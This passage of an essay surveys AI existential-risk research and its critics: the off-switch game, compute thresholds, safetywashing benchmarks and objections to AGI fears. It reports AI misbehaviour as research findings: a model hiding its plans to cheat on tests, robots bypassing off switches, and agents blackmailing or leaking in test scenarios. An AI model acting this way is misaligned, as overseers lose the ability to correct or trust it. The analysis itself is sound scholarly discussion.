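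In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger tried to repair the omission by starting from human extinction and working backward to research that might prevent it. They introduced the term "prepotent" for AI that would transform the world at least as much as humanity has and that humanity could not stop. They examined 29 research directions, describing a scenario that motivates each one and discussing how the research might backfire. They also questioned whether it is enough to study one person giving instructions to one AI system, and devoted much of the report to cases with many people, many systems, or both. Their scenarios include developers who race each other and people who grow dependent on machines and lose their own abilities. Of the agendas described here, ARCHES stays closest to the original concern about extinction, but progress on it is also the hardest to measure with a score.

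### The off-switch game

Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. If so, an off switch may not protect anyone. Researchers at MIRI tried to adjust an agent's objective so that it would accept being switched off, but could at best make it indifferent. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead uses a small mathematical model in which the agent is unsure what people want.

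The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot has a plan and moves first. It can switch itself off, carry out the plan immediately (disabling its off switch if necessary), or describe the plan and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human, but only she knows how much the plan is worth to her.

Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to the plan being worth +10 to the human and probability 0.4 to it being worth −20. Acting without permission is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the human to decide, she will approve the plan when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore does best by waiting and leaving the switch alone, even though it has no special rule about switches.

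Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express the robot's incentive to wait as follows:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

U is the value of the plan to the human, π(U) is the probability that she lets it go ahead, and E is the average over the robot's beliefs about U. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better alternative. In the example, Δ = 6 − 0 = 6. They prove that if the human always judges correctly, Δ is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. Her decision gives the robot free information about what she wants, which can't make a rational agent worse off.

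Real people make mistakes, and if the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, she stops some good plans and approves some bad ones. Waiting is then worth 6 × (1 − *e*) − 8 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*, which is still better than switching off if *e* is below 3/7, or about 43%. The result is much less reassuring when the robot is more confident. The table keeps the same payoffs and changes only the robot's probability that the plan is good.

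| Robot's probability that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Human error rate at which the robot stops waiting | What it does then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11*e* | 18% | Acts without permission |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% | Acts without permission |

A robot that is 99% sure of its plan therefore overrides a person who is wrong more than one time in fifty. Sometimes it should override people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool would be unwise to offer the child an off switch. But a robot that is confident and mistaken would also override people, and the off switch exists mainly to stop such a robot. Designers can't solve this by making the robot doubt everything, because a robot with too little confidence in its judgement is less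 useful, and the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

Later work tested how much the result depends on its assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human error. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code it has obtained is meant for the old version or the new one. Each combination is equally likely, and the payoffs from running the code are these:

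| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, she should refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. The average over both versions is then 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Old code can at worst fail harmlessly, while new code could crash her computer. The AI therefore bypasses the switch for old code, although both players are perfectly rational and want the same thing. If the AI could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself and the average would rise to 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that limited communication, or giving the human more information, can make an AI defer less.

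All these versions leave out the same three things. The first is the identity of the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that she could represent all of humanity, but humanity has no single set of preferences and nobody to use the switch on its behalf. The second is who owns the switch, which in practice would probably be the company that runs the system. The third is the possibility that the loss falls on someone other than the person who decides. Suppose that the plan in the first example earns the owner 10 whether or not it goes well, and that a failure causes other people a loss of 30. The totals are still +10 and −20, but a rational owner now approves the plan every time, so waiting for permission is worth −2 to everyone together, the same as if there were no switch. The mathematics is correct and the robot behaves as intended, but the danger now comes from the owner's incentives.

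### The main lines of research in 2025 and 2026

McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety*. They were most excited about interpretability, "black box" tests of a model's behaviour alone, and governance. One of the more common complaints was that the field had relied too much on theoretical argument, though nobody from MIRI was available to reply. In 2025 and 2026, technical researchers put much of their effort into four lines of work.

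*Training from feedback* addresses the problem of an AI system having the wrong objective. In the usual version, people compare pairs of answers from a language model. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. Developers also use AI systems as judges, and for programming and mathematics they use rewards based on automatic checks of the answers. In each case the reward is a stand-in for what people want, so a model may find ways to score well without doing what they want, which is called reward hacking. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model in training wrote out plans to cheat on programming tests in its step-by-step reasoning. When they penalised such plans heavily, the model often kept cheating but no longer wrote the plans down.

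*Interpretability* addresses opaque reasoning by tracing which internal parts of a network produce an answer. Researchers at Anthropic examined how one of their models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. The example shows why a model's own explanation is not enough, but it is a favourable case. The researchers said in 2025 that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the requests they had tried.

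*Dangerous-capability evaluations* test what a model could do if it tried, or if somebody used it for harm. Testers give it hacking exercises or questions about dangerous biology, often with its safeguards switched off, and companies compare the results with thresholds in their own safety policies. A success proves that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't find the right request, as happened with the image generator. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 tests of how AI agents behave, rather than what they can do. Of these, 34 run in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the outside world. In several of the 40, agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway, which is a problem for any method that only teaches a model what is right.

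*Automated alignment research* uses AI systems to do safety research. Its supporters expect AI to speed up the development of more powerful AI, and doubt that human researchers could keep up alone. In July 2023 OpenAI announced that it would try to build a roughly human-level alignment researcher and promised the project a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but it dissolved the team less than a year later. Research on the idea continued, and in 2025 Anthropic reported that AI agents could sometimes discover a hidden goal that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Hendrycks and colleagues had recommended planting such flaws in 2021, since a detector that misses a known flaw can't be trusted to find an unknown one. The main difficulty is the problem of scalable oversight from 2016. If people can't tell good alignment research from bad, an AI system that does the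 research badly or dishonestly could give them false confidence.

### Computing power as a measure of danger

Lawmakers have also treated the amount of computing power used to train a model as a sign of how dangerous it might be. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. An American executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same threshold in a law on advanced AI later that year.

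A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) times the number of tokens (the words and word fragments the model learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just above the European threshold and about an eighth of the American one. A developer can do this calculation before training, when there is no model to test yet. Most small companies and universities will know immediately that the rules don't apply to them.

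Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, criticised these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and methods let newer, smaller models outperform much larger ones from a year or two before. Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it spend longer on each answer or giving it tools, and a count of training operations doesn't include these gains. A fixed threshold would miss some dangerous models and catch some harmless ones. Hooker recommended thresholds that change over time and a risk index that combines compute with other measures.

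Her criticism is strongest against treating the compute threshold as a final judgment of a model's risk. Compute predicts ability fairly well among models of a similar age. A study of AI safety tests by the Center for AI Safety found a rank correlation of 0.965 between training compute and general capability in models that had not yet had chat training. This supports using compute as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, and the European law allows regulators to add models that fall below the threshold. But a threshold written into law in 2024 will be out of date long before anyone amends it, and compute does not show who will use a model or for what.

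### Safety scores that follow capability

Defenders of the computational approach can point out that its claims can be tested. Anyone with the right model can check whether a training method reduces cheating, while nobody can check a claim about a future superintelligence. Results can also carry over from simple systems to powerful ones. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human comparisons to train agents in simulated robotics and Atari games, and by 2022 the same basic method had helped to turn a language model into ChatGPT. Hendrycks and colleagues add that safety methods need time as well as testing. A peer-reviewed nineteenth-century proof of the four colour theorem, for example, stood for years before anyone found the flaw. Critch and Krueger agree that work on present systems can help with later ones, but warn that a technique that works today and fails on stronger systems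 could do harm by giving a false sense of security.

Training from feedback also made language models far more useful, and so helped to speed up the development that many safety researchers fear. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how often apparent progress in safety is really progress in capability. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, so they were testing their own field.

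Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They used principal component analysis to reduce these to one capability score per model, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test scores. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 would mean that the more capable model always does better on the safety test, and −1 that it always does worse. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, and they treated anything below 0.4 as low. In the table, a higher score on a benchmark always means a safer model.

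| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in oversight research | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 0.33 | 0.34 |
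| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people use to get harmful answers | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical conduct in text adventure games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the benchmarks mostly track capability. A company could raise its scores on these by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. How closely a benchmark tracks capability can depend on the formula it uses. Two common formulas measure whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, which also rewards accuracy itself, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy in language models. The other formula leaves accuracy out, and its correlation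 was 0.20.

The results at the bottom of the table matter more for existential risk. More capable models showed more knowledge of weapons, flattered users more and behaved somewhat worse in the adventure games. This contradicts the hope that models will automatically become safer as they improve, though the results are for 2024 models, and scores in the games differed little between models.

A benchmark can be useful even if it correlates highly with capability. If better models repeat fewer falsehoods, users benefit, and Ren and colleagues advise spending scarce research effort on problems that greater capability will not solve. Some benchmarks were also designed for purposes other than ranking models by safety. Researchers use QuALITY to study whether people can supervise a system that knows more than they do, and a correlation across models can't show whether such an experiment worked.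 Ren and colleagues reply that developers ignore limits of this kind. They criticise Google DeepMind for presenting one set of questions as a safety measure when its authors had meant it only as a comparison for another set.

They also call alignment theory, the practice of reasoning from large risks down to research problems, a "counterproductive paradigm". Their data do not support a claim that strong. MT-Bench measures whether a system gives the kind of answer people like, while the power-seeking argument concerns what a system would do when it could gain by deceiving people. The finding that popular alignment benchmarks measure general ability is a good reason to distrust the benchmarks, but it does not test the theory.

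Later studies support the warning but complicate the method. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model decides whether records of an agent's actions are safe. General knowledge correlated strongly with the main R-Judge score (0.76), but only weakly with the share of harmless records that a model correctly called safe (0.16). The main score was also easy to game. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with usable results.

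The tests also gave conflicting results about which models were safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the best result of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but was the worst at recognising harmless records in R-Judge. An agent can do well on AgentHarm by refusing a task or by being unable to finish it, so Llama's good result may partly reflect low capability. More knowledgeable models tended to do worse in fictional scenarios that gave them a chance to blackmail someone or leak secrets, with a correlation of −0.44. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* likewise found preliminary evidence in several benchmarks that misbehaviour or vulnerability to attack rises with capability. However, small samples make such figures unreliable. Wang and colleagues first found a strong trade-off between two of their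 tests, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was only 0.02 across 18.

Even a safety benchmark that is unrelated to capability may be a poor measure of harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% tested only for risks that researchers already knew about. About 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass and fail rates, and only 36 benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harm. This is a serious gap for research on existential risk, where the main concern is severity. Pass rates also don't account for how often a situation arises. In one of their examples, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of requests for hateful content. These rates look similar, but because requests for hateful content are both refused less often and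 more common in real conversations, users would receive harmful answers to them about six times as often.

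## The case that the threat rests on mistakes about machines

Safety tests can't measure the systems that people fear will cause extinction, because those systems don't exist yet. Some critics think better tests would not solve this problem, because the feared machine is a product of confused ideas. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, argues this in detail in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. He attributes the fear to three fallacies, which he calls unlimited generality, anthropomorphism and omnipotence. In his view, people imagine a machine that can learn to do anything, credit it with desires that only living things have, and assume that enough intelligence would give it power over everything else. The first two fallacies concern what kind of thing a machine is, and the third concerns how much intelligence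 can achieve in the physical world.

### A threshold that nobody can define

If AI becomes dangerous when it becomes general, somebody should be able to say when that happens, and Mueller argues that nobody can. The definitions in use support his argument. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that the term AGI became popular around 2000 among computer scientists who were frustrated that their field had narrowed to projects such as the chess computer Deep Blue. The term described an ambition, but people have since used it for a threshold, which they define in different ways.

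Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, collects several definitions of AGI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has described it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, defines it as any system that can turn $100,000 into $1 million. In one interview, the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, went through several descriptions and settled on systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio points out that this could apply to a calculator. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a commentary in *Nature* in which four researchers argued that, by reasonable standards, today's systems are already generally intelligent.

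In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that people in AI dispute whether "artificial general intelligence" means "anything coherent at all", while companies and governments make important decisions based on it. She also rejects the idea that intelligence is a single scale on which a machine could surpass people and keep improving. A system that is better than any mathematician at some proofs but worse than a child at tidying a room does not clearly rank above or below humans.

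Superintelligence can still make sense if intelligence has many dimensions, as Olle Häggström agrees it does in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He counts an increase in intelligence as a gain on at least one dimension without a loss on any other. By this standard nobody can rank the mathematician against the child, but a system that beat people on every dimension would clearly be more intelligent than they are. Mitchell's point is a stronger objection to charts that show AI rising along a single line towards and then beyond "human level", since progress on one dimension need not bring progress on the rest.

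The vagueness of the term "AGI" also affects what researchers work on. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) lists six ways that pursuing AGI leads the field astray, which Salvaggio, a co-author, explains in his own article. People appear to agree on a goal when they don't, and almost any result can count as progress towards a goal nobody has specified. Researchers also present choices about values as technical ones, adopt goals because data and money happen to be available, put off hard decisions in the hope that a general system will make them later, and leave out people whose lives the technology would change, such as workers and their unions. Salvaggio compares a language model that writes fluent sentences to a bridge that bears a load. The bridge works, but this doesn't confirm a theory that bridges understand gravity. The paper proposes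 replacing the single goal with many specific ones.

This is good advice about research goals, but it does little to weaken the argument for danger. That argument requires a system with broad competence, but not an exact point at which competence becomes general. Carlsmith's APS systems, for example, need to outperform people only at some tasks that bring power. The philosopher Leonard Dung likewise notes, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, that an AI might overpower humanity by being better in a few strategically important fields. The critics do show that AGI is a poor warning sign. If the *Nature* commentary is right, the world has already passed the threshold without a catastrophe. If it is wrong, people will still be arguing about the definition when a dangerous system arrives.

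### What a machine can learn without a clear score

Mueller's other objection to generality concerns how machines learn. A computer can train itself to a superhuman level at the board game Go because the rules decide who has won, so it can play millions of games against itself and learn from each result. Most of what people do has no such rule. Nobody can run a foreign policy a million times and score each result, and experts disagree even afterwards about whether it succeeded. Mueller concludes that self-training will produce machines that excel at well-defined tasks, but that these successes do not amount to unlimited intelligence.

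Results from 2026 are a fair test of this. The table shows three measures on which AI systems improved very quickly. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out for itself the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which humans can solve. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the software and similar tasks that the model completes half the time, based on how many hours they take a skilled human.

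| Measure | Earlier result | 2026 result | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% for the best model in March 2026 | 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September | Completing the levels efficiently |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | About 5% for the best model in July 2025 | 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra in September | A correct final answer |
| METR's time horizon | Under 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023 | At least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview | Mostly automatic checks of the finished work |

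The figures need some care. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the same model scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing its memory of the task, but the foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. The two FrontierMath scores come from different versions of the problem set, because Epoch AI, the institute behind the test, corrected it in June 2026 (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026). METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

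Even so, it is hard to call these systems narrow in the way that a chess computer is. GPT-6 Astra did well at both the games and the mathematics, and nobody had to build a separate program for each. The ARC-AGI-3 environments are a particular problem for Mueller's argument, because a player has to discover its goal. His point about scores is stronger. For every row of the table, someone could define success in advance and check it easily. The results are therefore evidence of rapid progress where a clear measure exists, but much weaker evidence about diplomacy, management or scientific judgement.

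Training from human feedback gives developers a rough score for open-ended tasks such as essays and advice, but it has taught some models to flatter their users. Mueller can cite this flattery as evidence that training works poorly without a true measure, while safety researchers can cite it as an example of reward hacking. The lack of a true measure limits how competent a machine becomes at a task, but also makes it harder to tell whether the machine is doing what anyone intended.

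Expert opinion before these results was closer to Mueller's. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 AI researchers, and Salvaggio reported in March 2025 that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. But the question was about only one route to AGI. A researcher could have given that answer and still expected another approach to succeed within a few years, so the survey doesn't quite support the title of his article.

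### Preferences without life

Mueller argues that people who fear AI anthropomorphize it, because they credit it with wants and only living things can have those. An animal must eat and avoid injury to survive, so what happens next matters to it. Nothing matters to a computer in this sense. It does not suffer when someone switches it off or benefit when it reaches its objective, and in Mueller's view any purpose it serves comes from its makers.

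This may well be true of wanting as something an animal feels, but the argument from power-seeking uses a less demanding notion. A chess program has no feelings, yet it protects its king, and an opponent who ignores this will lose. Dung defends a "deflationary" notion of goals, on which ascribing a goal to a system means describing a pattern in its behaviour. He points to game-playing agents that learned to collect points by moving in circles forever instead of playing the game as designed. Their behaviour had a direction that nobody intended, and whether the agents were alive made no difference to it.

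On the thin notion, a goal is only a pattern in behaviour, so nobody can assume that the pattern will continue in new circumstances or that it amounts to a long-term plan. The agent that goes in circles, for example, has no goal outside its game. Dung himself says that his reasoning applies best to systems trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards, and that it is harder to say what goal a system trained in another way would have. Mueller's objection therefore doesn't prove that machines can't have goals, but it is a fair warning against attributing a human character to them. Researchers have to determine by experiment how far present systems behave as if they had goals of their own, for instance in tests where the systems face shutdown.

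Mueller also offers a less alarming account of misalignment. Every law and contract has gaps, because nobody can foresee all the situations it will cover. People exploit the gaps, others notice, and lawmakers or judges close them. An AI system that follows the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose is doing what a clever tax lawyer does. On this account, misalignment is a familiar problem that institutions can already manage through feedback. Engineers will manage it the same way, by correcting a system when it goes wrong.

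The comparison fits most of the failures seen so far. When developers find that a model flatters its users or cheats on programming tests, they change the training. The comparison also explains why a badly specified objective need not lead to disaster, since few loopholes in tax law bring down the state. But correction works only if somebody notices the error while there is still time to act. A tax authority eventually sees the missing revenue, can recover from the loss, and can change the law even if taxpayers object. The OpenAI model that continued cheating but stopped writing down its plans shows that correction can hide an error instead of removing it. And if a system could prevent people from changing it, they might discover the most important gap in its objective when they could no longer fix it.

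Mueller's comparison therefore depends on a prediction that serious errors will be visible and reversible. That prediction is reasonable for a system that writes advertisements, but much less so for one that runs a company's computer security and understands how its overseers detect mistakes. Cautious pessimists such as Carlsmith also expect many errors to be corrected. They differ from Mueller mainly in thinking that correction could fail once when a single failure would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

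### Paperclips and diminishing returns

The best-known illustration of a misaligned machine is an AI that has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible and turns the whole world, including people, into paperclips. Mueller objects that this ignores diminishing returns. Extra units of almost anything are worth less the more of them there are, so a sensible producer would stop long before using up the planet.

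This is plainly right for a business. If a company spends half a cent on each clip and sells it for one cent, the price falls as the company sells more, and it stops producing when the price reaches half a cent. The machine in the example, however, sells nothing. Its objective is the number of clips, so the billionth counts as much as the first.

Diminishing returns could still restrain such a machine in two ways. It might have to buy its steel and electricity, so rising prices or a lack of money would stop it, at least until it found a way to earn more or to take what it needed without paying. Or the objective itself might have diminishing returns. Suppose the machine values *n* clips at √*n* but subtracts 0.001 for each clip. It then stops at 250,000 clips, because beyond that point another clip adds less than 0.001 to √*n*. Without the deduction, it would carry on indefinitely, because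 √*n* keeps growing, however slowly.

The shape of the objective also affects how willing a machine is to gamble. Suppose it can either safely make one million clips or try to seize the world's steel. The attempt has a 5% chance of yielding 100 million clips and a 95% chance that people shut the machine down before it makes any. A machine that maximizes the expected number of clips prefers the attempt, which yields five million on average. Under the square-root objective, the attempt is worth 0.05 × 10,000 = 500, so the machine chooses the safe option, which is worth 1,000.

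Mueller's objection includes sound engineering advice to give machines objectives that level off and account for harm to other people, but it does not show that the paperclip machine is incoherent. It also assumes that designers can choose the form of the objective, which conflicts with the argument from power-seeking.

### One word with two meanings

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that people who fear AI use the word "intelligence" in two senses and need both for their argument, rather than that the word is vague. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), they reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

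Müller and Cannon argue that a machine could escape human control only if it had general intelligence, meaning the kind that people have but more of it. This includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. They argue that the orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself several board games, has a great deal of instrumental intelligence but threatens nobody, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to consider more than the game and recognise that it runs on electricity, which people could cut off. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a program that could do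 this would not also ask whether winning is worth a human life.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary, extremely capable Go program. People who fear AI suppose that the program could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and conclude that it should kill all humans to improve its chances. According to Müller and Cannon, they also suppose that it could not think that some things are more important than winning at Go. It seems arbitrary to allow the program the first thought but not the second.

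Häggström replies that the program could have both thoughts, and that instrumental intelligence is enough for the whole argument. Suppose a paperclip machine considers whether to care about ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce, so it will usually keep the one it has, as Bostrom predicted. It would switch only in special cases. In one of Häggström's examples, a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the machine adopts a new goal, and offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The machine agrees because refusing would leave fewer paperclips.

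Dung makes a related distinction between moral understanding and moral motivation. A superintelligence might give the best answers to questions about what it ought to do, and write excellent papers on ethics, without caring about any of it. Müller and Cannon can reply that humans sometimes revise their deepest goals after reflection and act on the revised goals. Dung suggests that humans do not really revise their most basic drives, such as those for food and air, and that in any case AI systems may get their goals from a process separate from their reasoning, as when engineers choose a reward.

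Reflection could make a machine good only if morality were objective, a sufficiently intelligent agent could discover it, and the discovery would move the agent to act. Häggström calls this combination a "tall order", but he admits that if it holds, most of his reply fails. He also concedes that the reply is partly circular, since it assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal. Parts of the combination are popular with specialists. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of philosophers who study the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and about 41% towards the view that sincere moral judgements motivate. Dung thinks that even if this second view were true, it would not protect anyone, because its supporters would say that a machine that called killing wrong and then killed everyone had never made a genuine moral judgement.

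Häggström and Dung have the stronger argument about logic. The premises can use one sense of intelligence throughout, as long as the machine has a stable final goal and judges everything by it, but that is a large condition. Language models differ from the Go program because they learn from human writing and can produce thoughts on either side of Müller and Cannon's line, including moral objections like those GPT-4o gave Thorstad. Nobody knows yet which of these thoughts will govern a more capable system's actions, and neither side can settle that question by analysing what "intelligence" means.

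The practical disagreement is also smaller than it looks. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people design or use it badly, and that this may be a catastrophic risk. They add that they could be wrong about the main argument, and that it deserves investigation because so much is at stake.

### LeCun, Marcus and the risks that sceptics accept

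Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is probably the best-known sceptic among the people who built modern AI. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the impulse to dominate others is a product of evolution, and that AI lacks it because AI never had to evolve. This argument works well against the fear of vengeful robots found in films, but it is weaker against instrumental convergence, which does not depend on a survival instinct. LeCun also doubts that large language models will ever reach human-level intelligence, a view he repeated in September 2026 in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. If he is right, the danger may be further away, but a different design could still bring it. He expects machines to surpass people eventually and wants designers to build limits into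 their objectives, so he disagrees with the pessimists largely about how hard that will be.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider extinction by a rogue superintelligence very unlikely, though not impossible. They accept that AI could contribute to killing millions of people, for example if a government connected it to nuclear weapons. But they think a flawed system of limited intelligence is more likely to cause such a disaster than a highly intelligent one.

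The psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of claims made for language models, takes a similar position. Two days after Coxon resigned, Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. He defended Coxon against personal attacks and thought he was probably right about what people at the companies believe, but doubted that their expertise extended to how the world works outside their own field. Marcus does not believe machines are trying to take over now or will do so soon, though he thinks superintelligence will presumably come. Even then, he argues, someone would have to explain how a hostile motive and great intelligence would lead to everyone's death, and he has never seen a sophisticated explanation. He found the extinction story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book unconvincing.

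Marcus is nonetheless worried about AI. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, though he did not sign the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction (CGTN, *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'*, 2023). Around the same time he described how someone might use AI to cause chaos in financial markets, lead Americans to blame Russia, and set off an escalation that ended in nuclear war (Briefly, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*). By October 2026 he was warning that AI would lead to deaths and that neither self-regulation nor the White House's safety framework was sufficient (Moriarty, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, 2026). His nuclear scenario does not require an AI with goals or general intelligence, but the war would still be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense if it left survivors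 who could never rebuild.

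## The case that the research looks in the wrong place

Marcus's scenario for nuclear war starts with a person using AI to deceive. Researchers could test that AI model for years and find no hidden goal. Many critics of AI safety begin from cases like this. They can accept that AI is dangerous, and even that it could end civilization. They object that safety researchers look for the danger inside the model, when it depends on who controls the model and what people let it do.

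### What a test of the model leaves out

A fraudster who wants to steal passwords can ask a language model for an email that tells employees about a change to their benefits. The email is ordinary, and the harm comes from the web page it links to, which the model never sees. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this kind of fraud to argue that training can't teach a model to refuse the fraudster and still help an honest personnel department, because the two requests may be identical. They compare hoping for a model that nobody can misuse to hoping for a computer with the same property. They would put most of the defences outside the model, for example in email filters and web browsers.

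Accidents also have causes outside the software. In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but failed to classify her consistently, partly because its designers had not allowed for pedestrians away from a crossing. A safety researcher would call this a failure of generalisation, and better software might have saved her. But a second person in the car might also have saved her, and Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. It had also switched off the manufacturer's emergency braking. The remaining operator was looking at her phone, and Uber did little to check for phone use.

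Amodei and colleagues had defined an accident as harm that a system's designer did not intend. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe complained that few researchers had checked their categories against real deployments and disasters. They concluded that the technical vocabulary describes some of what goes wrong but needs a wider account of the people and organisations involved. The Tempe crash suggests why, because Uber had deliberately switched off the emergency braking to stop the car from driving erratically. That decision can't count as the mistake under a definition based on the designer's intentions.

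Dobbe later pursued the point with colleagues in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which concerns the "sociotechnical gap" between what people need from a system and what engineers can build into it. The paper criticizes most proposals for treating safety as a matter of technical design, operating conditions or the user's experience. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Dobbe made a similar criticism of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that about 30 governments backed.

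Engineers have to leave most of the world out of any calculation, and what they leave out can determine the answer. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) takes five "abstraction traps" that Andrew Selbst and colleagues described in 2019 in research on fairness and applies them to AI safety.

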